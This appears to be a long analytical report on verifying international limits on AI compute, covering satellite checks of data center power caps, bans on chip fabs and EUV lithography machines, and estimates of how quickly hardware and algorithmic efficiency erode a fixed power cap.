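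The test-ban treaty also allowed for small mistakes. Because nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. Data center owners have less excuse, since they know what they install, but a similar allowance could cover a site that exceeds the cap for a few weeks while workers replace its chillers.

### A cap per site, a national total or a very high ban

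A cap on each site is the most sensitive to errors in estimating power. With one estimate per site, many 1,500 MW sites would go undetected under a 1,000 MW cap. The parties could allow for this by setting the legal limit at 540 MW and raising an alarm only when an estimate exceeds 1,000 MW. Honest owners would then face only a 1 percent risk of a false alarm, and a 2,000 MW site would almost certainly be caught. However, the lower limit would cut the permitted size of a site by nearly half.

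Errors at individual sites would matter less under a cap on the national total, because they partly cancel. If a country had 20 sites of 500 MW each and the errors were independent, the total of 10,000 MW would be uncertain by only about 6 percent, and the alarm threshold could be set at around 11,400 MW. A national cap would also remove the incentive to split a large project into smaller ones, since every megawatt would count wherever it was.

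But a national total has two other problems. Errors shared by every site don't cancel out, so if every operator bought 20 percent more cooling than the formula assumes, a country exactly at its limit would appear to have 12,000 MW and would be falsely accused of exceeding it. The total also leaves out sites the monitor hasn't found. If the known sites held 80 percent of the country's capacity, the country could reach about 14,000 MW before the monitor raised an alarm. If they held only 46 percent, Epoch's estimate of its own coverage of the world's AI compute, the country could reach nearly 25,000 MW. Missed sites matter less under a per-site cap, because a missed 50 MW site would usually be legal anyway.

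A ban set far above the normal size of sites tolerates the most error in power estimates. No known data center is close to 5,000 MW of IT power, so if that were the legal limit, an observer could flag any site whose estimate exceeded it. Even if only 80 percent of estimates were within a factor of 2 of the true value, the observer would mistake a site the size of Colossus 2 for a violation about once in 200 times and would catch a 10,000 MW site 90 percent of the time.

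This works only while honest owners stay well below the ban. In late 2025, Epoch AI was still forecasting the first sites to pass a gigawatt of facility power, so a gigawatt ban would have had something like this margin a year or two earlier. Two sites now exceed a gigawatt of IT power alone, and others are approaching it. If the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 5,000 MW in about 20 months, though Epoch's projection for the next very large site, 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, implies slower growth. A 5,000 MW ban would also permit every AI data center now running, and better chips and algorithms would weaken it further.

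For nuclear tests, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a limit that existing methods could check, building the monitoring network for a lower one, and reducing the limit as experience accumulated. AI restrictions could follow the same sequence, starting with a ban on only the largest data centers and using calibration visits to prepare for a stricter cap. But every site built in the meantime might exceed the later cap, and its owner would then have to shrink it in a way that satellites could confirm. The owner of Colossus 2 could remove rows of coolers, but New Carlisle has no visible coolers, so Amazon might have to demolish buildings there.

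## Could limits on chip factories and lithography machines be checked from outside?

Owners could comply with any data center limit that satellites can check and still fill their sites with better chips. A limit on chip production would restrict the supply of those chips to both declared and hidden data centers.

Fabs build up a chip's circuits in layers on thin disks of silicon called wafers. A treaty could stop countries from building new fabs, bar existing fabs from making the most advanced chips, or stop the spread of the EUV lithography machines that print the finest layers. Satellites would help a lot in verifying a ban on new fabs, but very little in verifying the other two limits.

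### Few factories and one supplier of machines

Few companies can make the processors for AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In 2025, most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's "five-nanometer" process, which probably only two or three plants could run. ("Five-nanometer" is a label for a generation of technology, not a measurement.) Two or three companies also dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

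TSMC, Samsung and Intel make their most advanced processors at roughly ten sites in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Ireland. China's SMIC adds at least one in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart put the number at fewer than 20 fabs. The number depends on whether one counts buildings or campuses, since TSMC's Arizona campus alone will have at least four fabs.

A leading-edge fab costs roughly $20 billion and takes years to build. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production.

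The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. It recorded sales of 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard type at about 65 that year. It planned to increase capacity by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30 percent for 2028, to about 110. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that 17 EUV machines brought in €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each.

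### What a fab looks like from above

Analysts have published much less about recognizing fabs than about recognizing data centers, so the table is mostly inferred from what a fab needs to run.

| Visible feature | Why a fab has it | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Very large, heavy building | It holds the cleanroom, a hall with filtered air | Whether the cleanroom is full, half empty or unfinished |
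| Tall columns and storage tanks | Fabs use very pure nitrogen and other gases around the clock | Which chips the gases help to make |
| Water treatment plant | Workers rinse wafers with purified water after many steps | How many wafers leave the building |
| Substation and cooling towers | The machines and air filters run day and night | How advanced the machines are |
| Enclosed bridges between buildings | Some carry wafers on overhead tracks | Whether a particular bridge carries wafers or people |

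Factories for display screens also have cleanrooms and gas plants, so an observer might confuse them with chip fabs for a while. Bridges between buildings matter because two halls that look like separate fabs may work as one. If observers didn't check for bridges, owners could get around a treaty limit on each fab's size by building several small halls and connecting them.

The size of a fab's cleanroom limits how many machines fit inside, which gives a rough upper bound on output. Estimating actual output is much harder. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that site's IT power from satellite images and public sources. A fab's cooling equipment would likewise indicate its power, but the number of chips made with a given amount of power varies. An advanced wafer takes more electricity than a simple one because it goes through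 more steps, so a 100 MW fab could be making many simple wafers or far fewer advanced ones.

Power use doesn't reveal EUV machines either. Each draws roughly a megawatt, so ten of them would add about a tenth to the load of a 100 MW fab. Outside estimates of a data center's power can easily be wrong by more than that. The ultraviolet light never leaves the machine, because air absorbs it.

### A ban on new fabs

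Satellites could check a ban on building new fabs better than a freeze on data centers, mainly because fabs take longer to build. A monitor with one image a month would have about 40 chances to notice a fab that took as long to build as TSMC's first in Arizona, but only about eight to notice a data center built as quickly as Colossus 2. A fab is also harder to hide in an old warehouse, because its machines need a floor that hardly vibrates.

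CFi.CN's *卫星遥感确认半导体资本开支加速 洁净室板块迎建设高峰* (2026), an article on a Chinese investor site, summarizes a recent trial of this. Stock analysts used images from China's Jilin-1 satellites to follow the American memory maker Micron's projects in Idaho, New York, Singapore and Japan, and TSMC's in Arizona. The progress they saw at Micron's sites broadly matched the company's announcements. This is encouraging, but the analysts knew where to look and what each building was, as the Federation of American Scientists did at Ajman. They were also writing for investors and recommending companies that fit out cleanrooms.

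According to the article, foreign fab construction moves from ground clearing and structural work to cleanrooms and building services. Much of the later work happens indoors. A company could build several shells before a treaty took effect and equip them afterwards, so the treaty should list unfinished shells by location and specify which ones their owners may complete. Without inspectors, the monitor couldn't easily tell whether an owner was equipping a shell it wasn't allowed to complete, though new gas tanks or cooling towers beside the shell would be a strong hint.

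Three fabs in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, are a harder test because their owners had reasons for secrecy. The Financial Times reported on them in 2025 and published satellite images from Planet Labs. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the complex had been under construction since 2022, and Huawei had apparently begun operating one of the fabs. The images showed how fast the site had grown and that the buildings shared a distinctive style, which might help an analyst find others. But according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*, the newspaper's claim that Huawei was behind all three sites rested on people familiar with the matter and on visits nearby.

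The first public lead came from an American trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association. It had described a Huawei fab network with an estimated $30 billion in state funding, according to eeNews Europe, and rumors of five plants were circulating by 2023.

Even after the images appeared, observers disagreed about who ran the buildings. DIGITIMES cites sources who think the plant identified as Huawei's probably belonged to SwaySure, a memory company. It also cites a satellite analysis by the Korean outlet The Elec that suggests SwaySure runs three fabs. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei owns and operates fabs paid for with money raised by SiCarrier, a toolmaker Huawei set up. No follow-up with newer images of Guanlan seems to have appeared in 2026.

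This disagreement matters for export controls, which often name particular companies. It would matter less under a treaty, because China would be responsible for all three buildings whoever ran them. The difference between a memory fab and a processor fab would matter if the ban covered only processors. AI chips need both memory and processors, so a ban could cover all large new fabs without distinguishing between them. That ban would also stop new plants that make chips for phones and cars, which governments may find unacceptable.

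### A ban on advanced production at existing fabs

A narrower clause could let old fabs keep running as long as they made no leading-edge chips. Satellites could hardly check this, because a fab can switch to a newer process by changing machines and recipes indoors, and the trucks that deliver those machines look like the ones that deliver spare parts.

Analysts of nuclear weapons plants have the same difficulty. Newsmax's *Satellite Images Show Upgrades at China's Nuclear Sites* (2026) describes images of new construction at sites in Sichuan, including vents and heat dispersers on a building where experts believe China makes warhead cores. The Harvard physicist Hui Zhang cautioned that some of the changes could be safety upgrades. "We don't know how many warheads have been produced," he said, "but we just see the plant expansion."

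Outsiders learn about SMIC's technology largely by taking its chips apart. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights examined the processor in a new Huawei phone and concluded that SMIC had made it with an improved version of its earlier process, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). TechInsights called this China's most advanced domestic chipmaking so far.

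This method doesn't require the Chinese government's permission, but someone has to obtain a chip. Huawei sells phones to the public, but a government breaking a treaty could keep its AI chips in its own data centers, and foreign laboratories might wait years for a sample. A sample also shows only that a fab can make the chip, not how many it has made.

Small amounts of production also matter. Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so about 60 fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer. If 50 of those work, a million working chips would require 20,000 wafers, which a modest leading-edge fab could process in a month. With enough memory and packaging, a million H100s would have about two-thirds of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2. A fab could therefore make legal phone chips for eleven months of the year and forbidden AI chips for one, with no visible change in its gas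 tanks or cooling towers.

A rule that closed a whole fab would be easier to check. If its cooling towers stopped steaming, its roof stayed cold and the gas deliveries ended, the fab would very probably be idle. But one fab often makes chips for many kinds of products, and closing it would stop production of all of them.

### A ban on transferring or building EUV machines

Nearly all the useful evidence about transfers of lithography machines would come from the supplier. ASML knows where it delivers each machine, and the Dutch government decides on export licenses. Delivery and licensing records can be checked without the consent of the suspected state, although this isn't remote observation. Access to them depends on the cooperation of the Netherlands, so a treaty between only the United States and China couldn't rely on them.

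The public accounts are less informative. Tom's Hardware reports that in the third quarter of 2026, China bought 23 percent of ASML's equipment by value, Taiwan 32 percent and South Korea 31 percent. Export controls bar ASML from selling EUV machines to China, but these shares cover every type of lithography machine, so a reader couldn't use them to confirm that no EUV machines went there.

A ban on new machines would also have to cover upgrades. In 2025, ASML upgraded many machines at customers' fabs so that they could process more wafers. An upgrade kit is much smaller than a machine, and a satellite would have almost no chance of identifying a kit in transit.

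Domestic construction is harder to detect than transfer because no outside supplier has to record it. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* adds that the team finished it in early 2025 and that it fills nearly an entire factory floor. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The official target for chips was 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

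The information came from people familiar with the project. Satellite images would have shown only the laboratory's roof. Outsiders had also underestimated the project's progress. Earlier in 2025, ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years" to build such a machine.

Supplier records might have provided an earlier but partial clue. According to Jacobs, engineers took parts from older ASML machines bought on secondary markets, and some other used equipment came from Chinese auction sites. A manufacturer can track a €240 million machine much more easily than parts from one dismantled years ago.

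Two later developments in 2026 followed the same pattern. In July, Reuters identified the state-owned company Aishengna as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion DUV machines. These use deep-ultraviolet light, the technology before EUV, with a layer of water under the lens to sharpen the image. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) attributes the news to an unnamed source. Company and recruitment records showed that Aishengna, which has no website, shared a Shanghai address with a lithography startup. Aishengna reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML had the capacity to make around 130 immersion machines in 2026.

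In the autumn, a startup called Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives the claimed output as just over 15 watts, apparently measured where the light forms. Early versions of one ASML production machine had 125 to 150 watts left after mirrors collected and focused the light, which was still far too little for mass production. Langdao expects to need another three to five years. In July, Reuters still described the Shenzhen prototype as years from production.

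MIRI's draft describes the AI chip supply chain as "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". The Shenzhen prototype only partly supports the second claim. Copying the machine has taken years and the prototype still hasn't produced a chip, but the team kept it out of the news for most of a year after finishing it.

DUV machines can also make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times. SMIC can't buy EUV machines and presumably relies on this technique, which is slower and more expensive. A ban on EUV alone would therefore raise the cost of advanced chips without stopping their production.

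### How long before a limit on production would matter

The features that make fabs easy to watch also delay the effect of banning new ones. If a fab takes three years to build, a construction ban would not affect chip supply for the first three years. Fabs already running would keep running, and any unfinished ones the treaty exempted would open on schedule.

The many existing chips would also keep working. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. If those sites average 1,000 H100 equivalents per megawatt, slightly below the figure for the five largest, they hold about 16 million H100 equivalents. Epoch estimates that it has located 46 percent of the world's AI compute, which would make the total about 34 million, or 23 times Colossus 2. The uncertainty in Epoch's coverage alone gives a range of 20 to 52 million.

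If production stopped, AI chips might stay in use for longer than the "only a few years" that MIRI's draft gives as their life cycle. Owners often replace chips because better ones have become available, and they would then have less reason to do so. They could also keep spares, or run chips more gently to make them last.

The table shows how much of today's stock of chips would remain after a complete halt in production. It makes the simplifying assumptions that the stock had been doubling every year and that every chip lasts exactly the lifetime given in the column heading.

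| Years after the halt | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 57% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 0% | 77% | 97% |
| 4 | 0% | 52% | 94% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 88% |

After a total halt in chip production, the world's AI compute would decline slowly at first because most chips in a fast-growing stock are new. If chips last five years, three-quarters of that compute would still be running after three years.

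A ban on new fabs would be much weaker than a total halt. Suppose last year's output makes up about half the current stock of AI chips, and existing fabs keep producing at that rate. After five years, the world would have about two and a half times as much AI compute as today. Fabs could raise that total by making AI chips in place of some phone chips, and more efficient new chips would raise it further.

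The delay also gives the other parties more time to respond to cheating. A government that secretly started a fab would wait years for its first chips and then have to make enough of them to matter. Its rivals could spend a year arguing about whether a suspicious building was a fab and still have time to start their own. A data center could be finished in less than that year.

### Chip production in MIRI's draft treaty

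Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let AI chip production continue under monitoring that starts at the fab and follows each chip until it is installed at a declared site. The monitoring would cover processors and high-bandwidth memory, as well as the testing, packaging and assembly that turn them into finished servers. Production would have to stop where monitoring isn't feasible. The proposal doesn't ban new fabs or rely on satellites to watch them.

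The draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because chips wear out or become outdated, while a fab can keep producing them for many years. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but selling chipmaking equipment would need unanimous approval from the treaty's Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. Without this rule, a country could join, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw. Selling chips or equipment to a country outside the agreement would need permission from the treaty's technical body, which would normally refuse.

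The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing enough to replace old chips and add modestly to the total. This would directly limit growth in the stock of chips, since output from existing fabs would count toward the cap. A separate article would ban research into better chip manufacturing and more efficient AI chips.

Verifying that cap requires someone to count the chips. Without inspectors, the rule against unmonitored production would require every AI chip line to close, but a satellite couldn't tell whether a fab was still making AI chips among its other products. The draft discusses banning all new AI chips if monitoring fails, but says this would also require some monitoring at the fabs to confirm that they had closed or were making something else.

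One of the draft's precedents is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors stationed outside certain missile factories could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. This kept most of the work inside private, which chipmakers would also want. But checking only large vehicles could miss smuggled chips, because the standard box for moving wafers around a fab would fit in the trunk of a car. It holds 25 wafers, enough for about 1,250 working H100 processors.

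## How fast does the power needed for a given capability fall?

A limit on megawatts, buildings or chips restrains AI developers only while they need more than it allows. They need less each year for the same result, because new chips do more calculation per watt and better training methods (algorithmic progress) require less calculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. Chips improve at a fairly steady, well-documented rate, but published estimates of how much algorithmic progress reduces the calculation needed each year range from a factor of about 2 to a factor of 60.

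### The formula

Suppose that training a model takes C operations and the developer wants to finish in T seconds. The chips could in theory perform s operations per second for each watt they draw. In practice they achieve only a fraction u of that, called utilization, partly because they spend time waiting for data. The power needed is:

P = C / (T × u × s)

Let h be the hardware efficiency gain, the factor by which s rises in a year. Let a be the algorithmic efficiency gain, the factor by which C falls in a year for a fixed capability. After t years, the same capability takes C / a<sup>t</sup> operations, and each watt supports s × h<sup>t</sup> operations per second. If T and u stay the same and P<sub>0</sub> is the power needed today, then:

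P(t) = P<sub>0</sub> / (h × a)<sup>t</sup>

The formula applies to IT power, and to facility power if PUE doesn't change. It assumes the developer can buy the newest chips. A developer who has to keep old chips gets no benefit from h but still benefits from a, because better methods usually run on old chips too.

### Chips improve about 1.4 times a year

The usual figure for h comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, h is 1.4 and efficiency doubles every two years. In 2024, Nvidia's H100 could perform up to 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second per watt on 16-bit numbers, and a Meta chip up to 2.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) repeats the 40 percent figure, and no newer measurement seems to have replaced it.

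Growth at the largest single data centers provides a rough check. Epoch AI puts the doubling time at seven months for compute and ten for power, which means they grow by factors of about 3.3 and 2.3 a year. Compute per megawatt at these sites has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so the older figure still looks right.

### Estimates for training methods

Researchers have to infer the value of *a* from released models. They use each model's release date, its test scores and an estimate of its training compute, because many companies keep the actual figure secret.

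The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024. It starts from a known relation between a model's error L in predicting text, its number of adjustable parameters N, and the amount of training text D:

L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

The other letters are constants. The study assumed that each parameter and each piece of text counted for more every year, at a steady exponential rate, and fitted those rates to models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given error fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports this result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, based on 231 models. That range corresponds to a yearly factor of 1.8 to 6.3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)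 still cites "roughly 2-6x".

This figure is best treated as a historical estimate. It stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems. The study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Anson Ho, who worked on the study, wrote in Epoch AI's 2026 review *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower.

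Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed a different problem. AI tests become too easy within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. They combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F like this:

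capability = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

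That result rests on only twelve Llama models. The first two families imply yearly improvement factors of 5 and 4, while the third, Llama 3.1, implies 20. Statistical uncertainty in each estimate widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates the fall more directly, using models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index of ten tests. For each score level, Scher picked out every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. The average, weighted toward the levels he trusted most, was a factor of 57 a year, which he rounds to 60.

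Many of these lines have only a few points. One fell by a factor of 2 a year and another by a factor of 30,000. The steepest line began with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute. Training methods hadn't improved tenfold in that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and one other large model, the average dropped to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure. He expects about 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

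The estimates differ so much partly because the rate depends on whether one follows the average developer or the most efficient model anyone has built. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, February 2026) analyzed the scores of 809 models on one test of knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold per year. But the least compute used by any major developer's model to reach a fixed low score fell by a factor of 50 between January 2023 and early 2025, when the data end, or about 6-fold per year. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000, or about 60-fold per year.

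| Source | What it compares | Central estimate of a | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error in predicting text, pre-training only | 3 | 2–6 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average progress on one test | 3.5 | – |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models on a combined scale | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgment of the evidence | 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Least compute used to reach each score | 16 or 60 | 2–200 |

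The 2026 literature hasn't narrowed this range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of a 3- to 60-fold fall per year. Tadepalli notes that estimates differ by an order of magnitude. In his model of whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips, this rate accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty.

### Why catching up is faster than advancing

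Scher measured how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Under a power cap, this catch-up rate determines how soon a small site could match today's best systems. The rate of frontier progress, which is how fast improved methods raise the highest capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute, determines how fast the best systems would keep improving under the cap.

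Catching up is probably faster, mainly because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Ho's review describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT model while using 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT itself. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does little to create new ones. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, while Scher included them on the reasonable grounds that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones.

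Followers also know that the goal is achievable, and they may know how the leader reached it. The first model to reach a new level is often inefficient, because its developer used a lot of compute to get there early. Mertens and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top scorer in their last period, was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

Their results for the frontier are much less dramatic than those for small models. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to compute. The top models at the end of their data used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as those at the start. They conclude that frontier progress could slow significantly if compute stopped growing. However, their data end in March 2025, and according to Ho's review, capabilities then improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

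Scher's critics disagreed with his method more than with his rate. In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher predicted that within a year, someone would match its score with a twentieth as many operations. A reader who had called the method unreliable predicted a thirteenth in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The reader also warned that such scores overstate real progress because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests.

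### Gains that may appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Together, these improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better training data, brought the total to 76. The rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a factor of 22,000 over the same period.

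Scale could explain most of that gap. Older language models used a design called the LSTM, and modern ones use the transformer, introduced in 2017. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 and got a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text also saves more compute in large runs. They estimate that efficiency improved 3,360-fold in total, or 2.1-fold a year.

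If they are right, much of what looks like steady invention came from two ideas that saved more compute as training runs got larger. They suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could therefore slow algorithmic progress. The formula could also overstate how far power needs fall, because a developer trying to match an old capability with less compute uses smaller training runs, where such improvements save less.

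The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also stops at methods from 2023 and takes its figure for data from other papers. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared old and new model designs and training data, and found that most of the gains between 2019 and 2025 came from the data. That would help explain a puzzle in Ho's review. If efficiency grew 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet their designs don't look that different. It is unclear whether gains from better data also depend on scale.

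### A 1,000 MW example

Suppose that reaching some capability takes 1,000 MW today. The table shows how much power it would take a year from now, with h = 1.4 and the same training time.

| a | Basis | Power needed after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better chips only | 714 MW |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation | 340 MW |
| 3 | History to 2023 | 238 MW |
| 6 | Combined capability scale | 119 MW |
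| 16 | Catching up, median | 45 MW |
| 60 | Catching up, weighted average | 12 MW |

Even at the slowest of these estimated rates of algorithmic progress, the power needed falls by about two-thirds. At a = 16, the site would need only about 27 chillers like those at Colossus 2, which is below the 30-chiller limit in the sample freeze clause. Uncertainty about chips matters far less. With a = 6, raising h from 1.3 to 1.5 lowers the power needed only from 128 to 111 MW.

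For a capability that someone has already demonstrated, values of a between 6 and 16 seem most plausible, because this range includes Ho's best guess and the faster estimates depend heavily on a few unusual models. For progress at the frontier, a value of 3 or somewhat less may be more accurate.

### Other ways to get more from the same power

The formula holds training time and utilization fixed, but a developer short of power could change both. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) finds that the median training time of notable models rose from 347 hours (about two weeks) in 2023 to 1,572 hours (about nine weeks) in 2025. A site that trains for 4.5 times as long can do 4.5 times as many operations without drawing more power.

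Lengthening a run eventually stops being worthwhile, because the developer could instead start later with better methods. If the method can't change during a run and the chips stay the same, the best run for a given deadline lasts 1 / ln a years. That is about 11 months at a = 3 and just under 7 months at a = 6, so the typical 2025 run could still be at least three times longer.

Raising utilization from a third to a half would yield 1.5 times as much computation. A site that starts at a third can at most triple its computation this way.

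Chips can also work with less precise numbers. An 8-bit operation takes roughly half the work of a 16-bit one, so a chip can do about twice as many per second. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that number formats designed for AI added to the 36 percent annual growth in 16-bit performance. Epoch AI's 40 percent figure for h is also based on 16-bit operations, so it doesn't include the gain from switching to 8 bits. Developers can't keep halving the number of bits, though, because rounding errors eventually damage the model.

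These gains multiply. In the example with a = 6, doubling the training time would cut the power needed from 119 MW to 60 MW, raising utilization from a third to a half would cut it to 40 MW, and switching from 16 to 8 bits would cut it to 20 MW. Unlike h and a, these are mostly one-time savings, so a developer who already uses 8-bit numbers can't get the last saving again.

A developer can also use less compute for training and more for answering. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and according to Ho's review, this improved the early ones on some tests as much as about 10 times more training compute would have. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

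The price of using a trained model to answer questions is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given test performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. That factor of 3 matches the historical figure for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that the two numbers measure different things, and it attributes most of the savings in answering to distillation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work.

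*The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the most capable models on tests grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. A developer under a power cap could match last year's best model with far less power, but might need much of the power it saved to run this year's best model for its users.

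## How long would a fixed cap hold back the most capable systems?

The largest data centers can support more capable AI each year because they use more power, their chips do more calculation per watt, and developers get more out of each calculation. A fixed cap on site power stops only the growth in power. If chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates, developers under the cap would take roughly four to five years to reach what they would otherwise reach in three.

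### What a cap removes

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. At the largest site it grows like this:

E(t) = E<sub>0</sub> × (g × h × a)<sup>t</sup>

Here g is the yearly growth factor for the power of the largest site, and h and a are again the yearly gains from chips and algorithms. Epoch AI found that the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months, so g is 2<sup>12/10</sup>, or about 2.3. The calculations below use 1.4 for h and several values for a.

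A fixed cap sets g to 1. Since the three factors multiply, their contributions to growth add up as logarithms, and the share that the cap removes is:

ln g / (ln g + ln h + ln a)

| a | Yearly growth without a cap | Yearly growth under a cap | Cut in logarithmic growth rate | A level due in 3 years arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 6.8× | 2.9× | 44% | 5.3 years |
| 3 | 9.6× | 4.2× | 37% | 4.7 years |
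| 6 | 19× | 8.4× | 28% | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 32× | 14× | 24% | 3.9 years |

After three years without a cap, the largest site would use about 12 times as much power as today. Under a cap, better chips and algorithms would have to make up for the missing factor of 12. This would take another 1.7 years at 4.2-fold improvement a year, or another 1.2 years at 8.4-fold.

The delay grows the longer the cap lasts. Each further year's worth of uncapped progress adds about seven months to the delay if a is 3, or a little under five if a is 6.

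### What the calculation assumes

- The cap equals today's record. A 5,000 MW ban wouldn't affect anyone for about 20 months, and with a = 3 it would delay the three-year level by only nine months.
- Developers train each model at one site. Epoch AI notes that developers have already trained across several campuses, though not yet at the largest scale. A dozen linked sites, each at the cap, would match the uncapped site of three years from now and cancel the delay.
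- Training runs don't get longer. Tripling their length would recover about nine months if a is 3.
- Owners can buy the newest chips.
- Capability depends only on effective compute.
- Site power would otherwise have kept growing 2.3-fold a year.
- Chips and algorithms improve as fast under a cap as without one.

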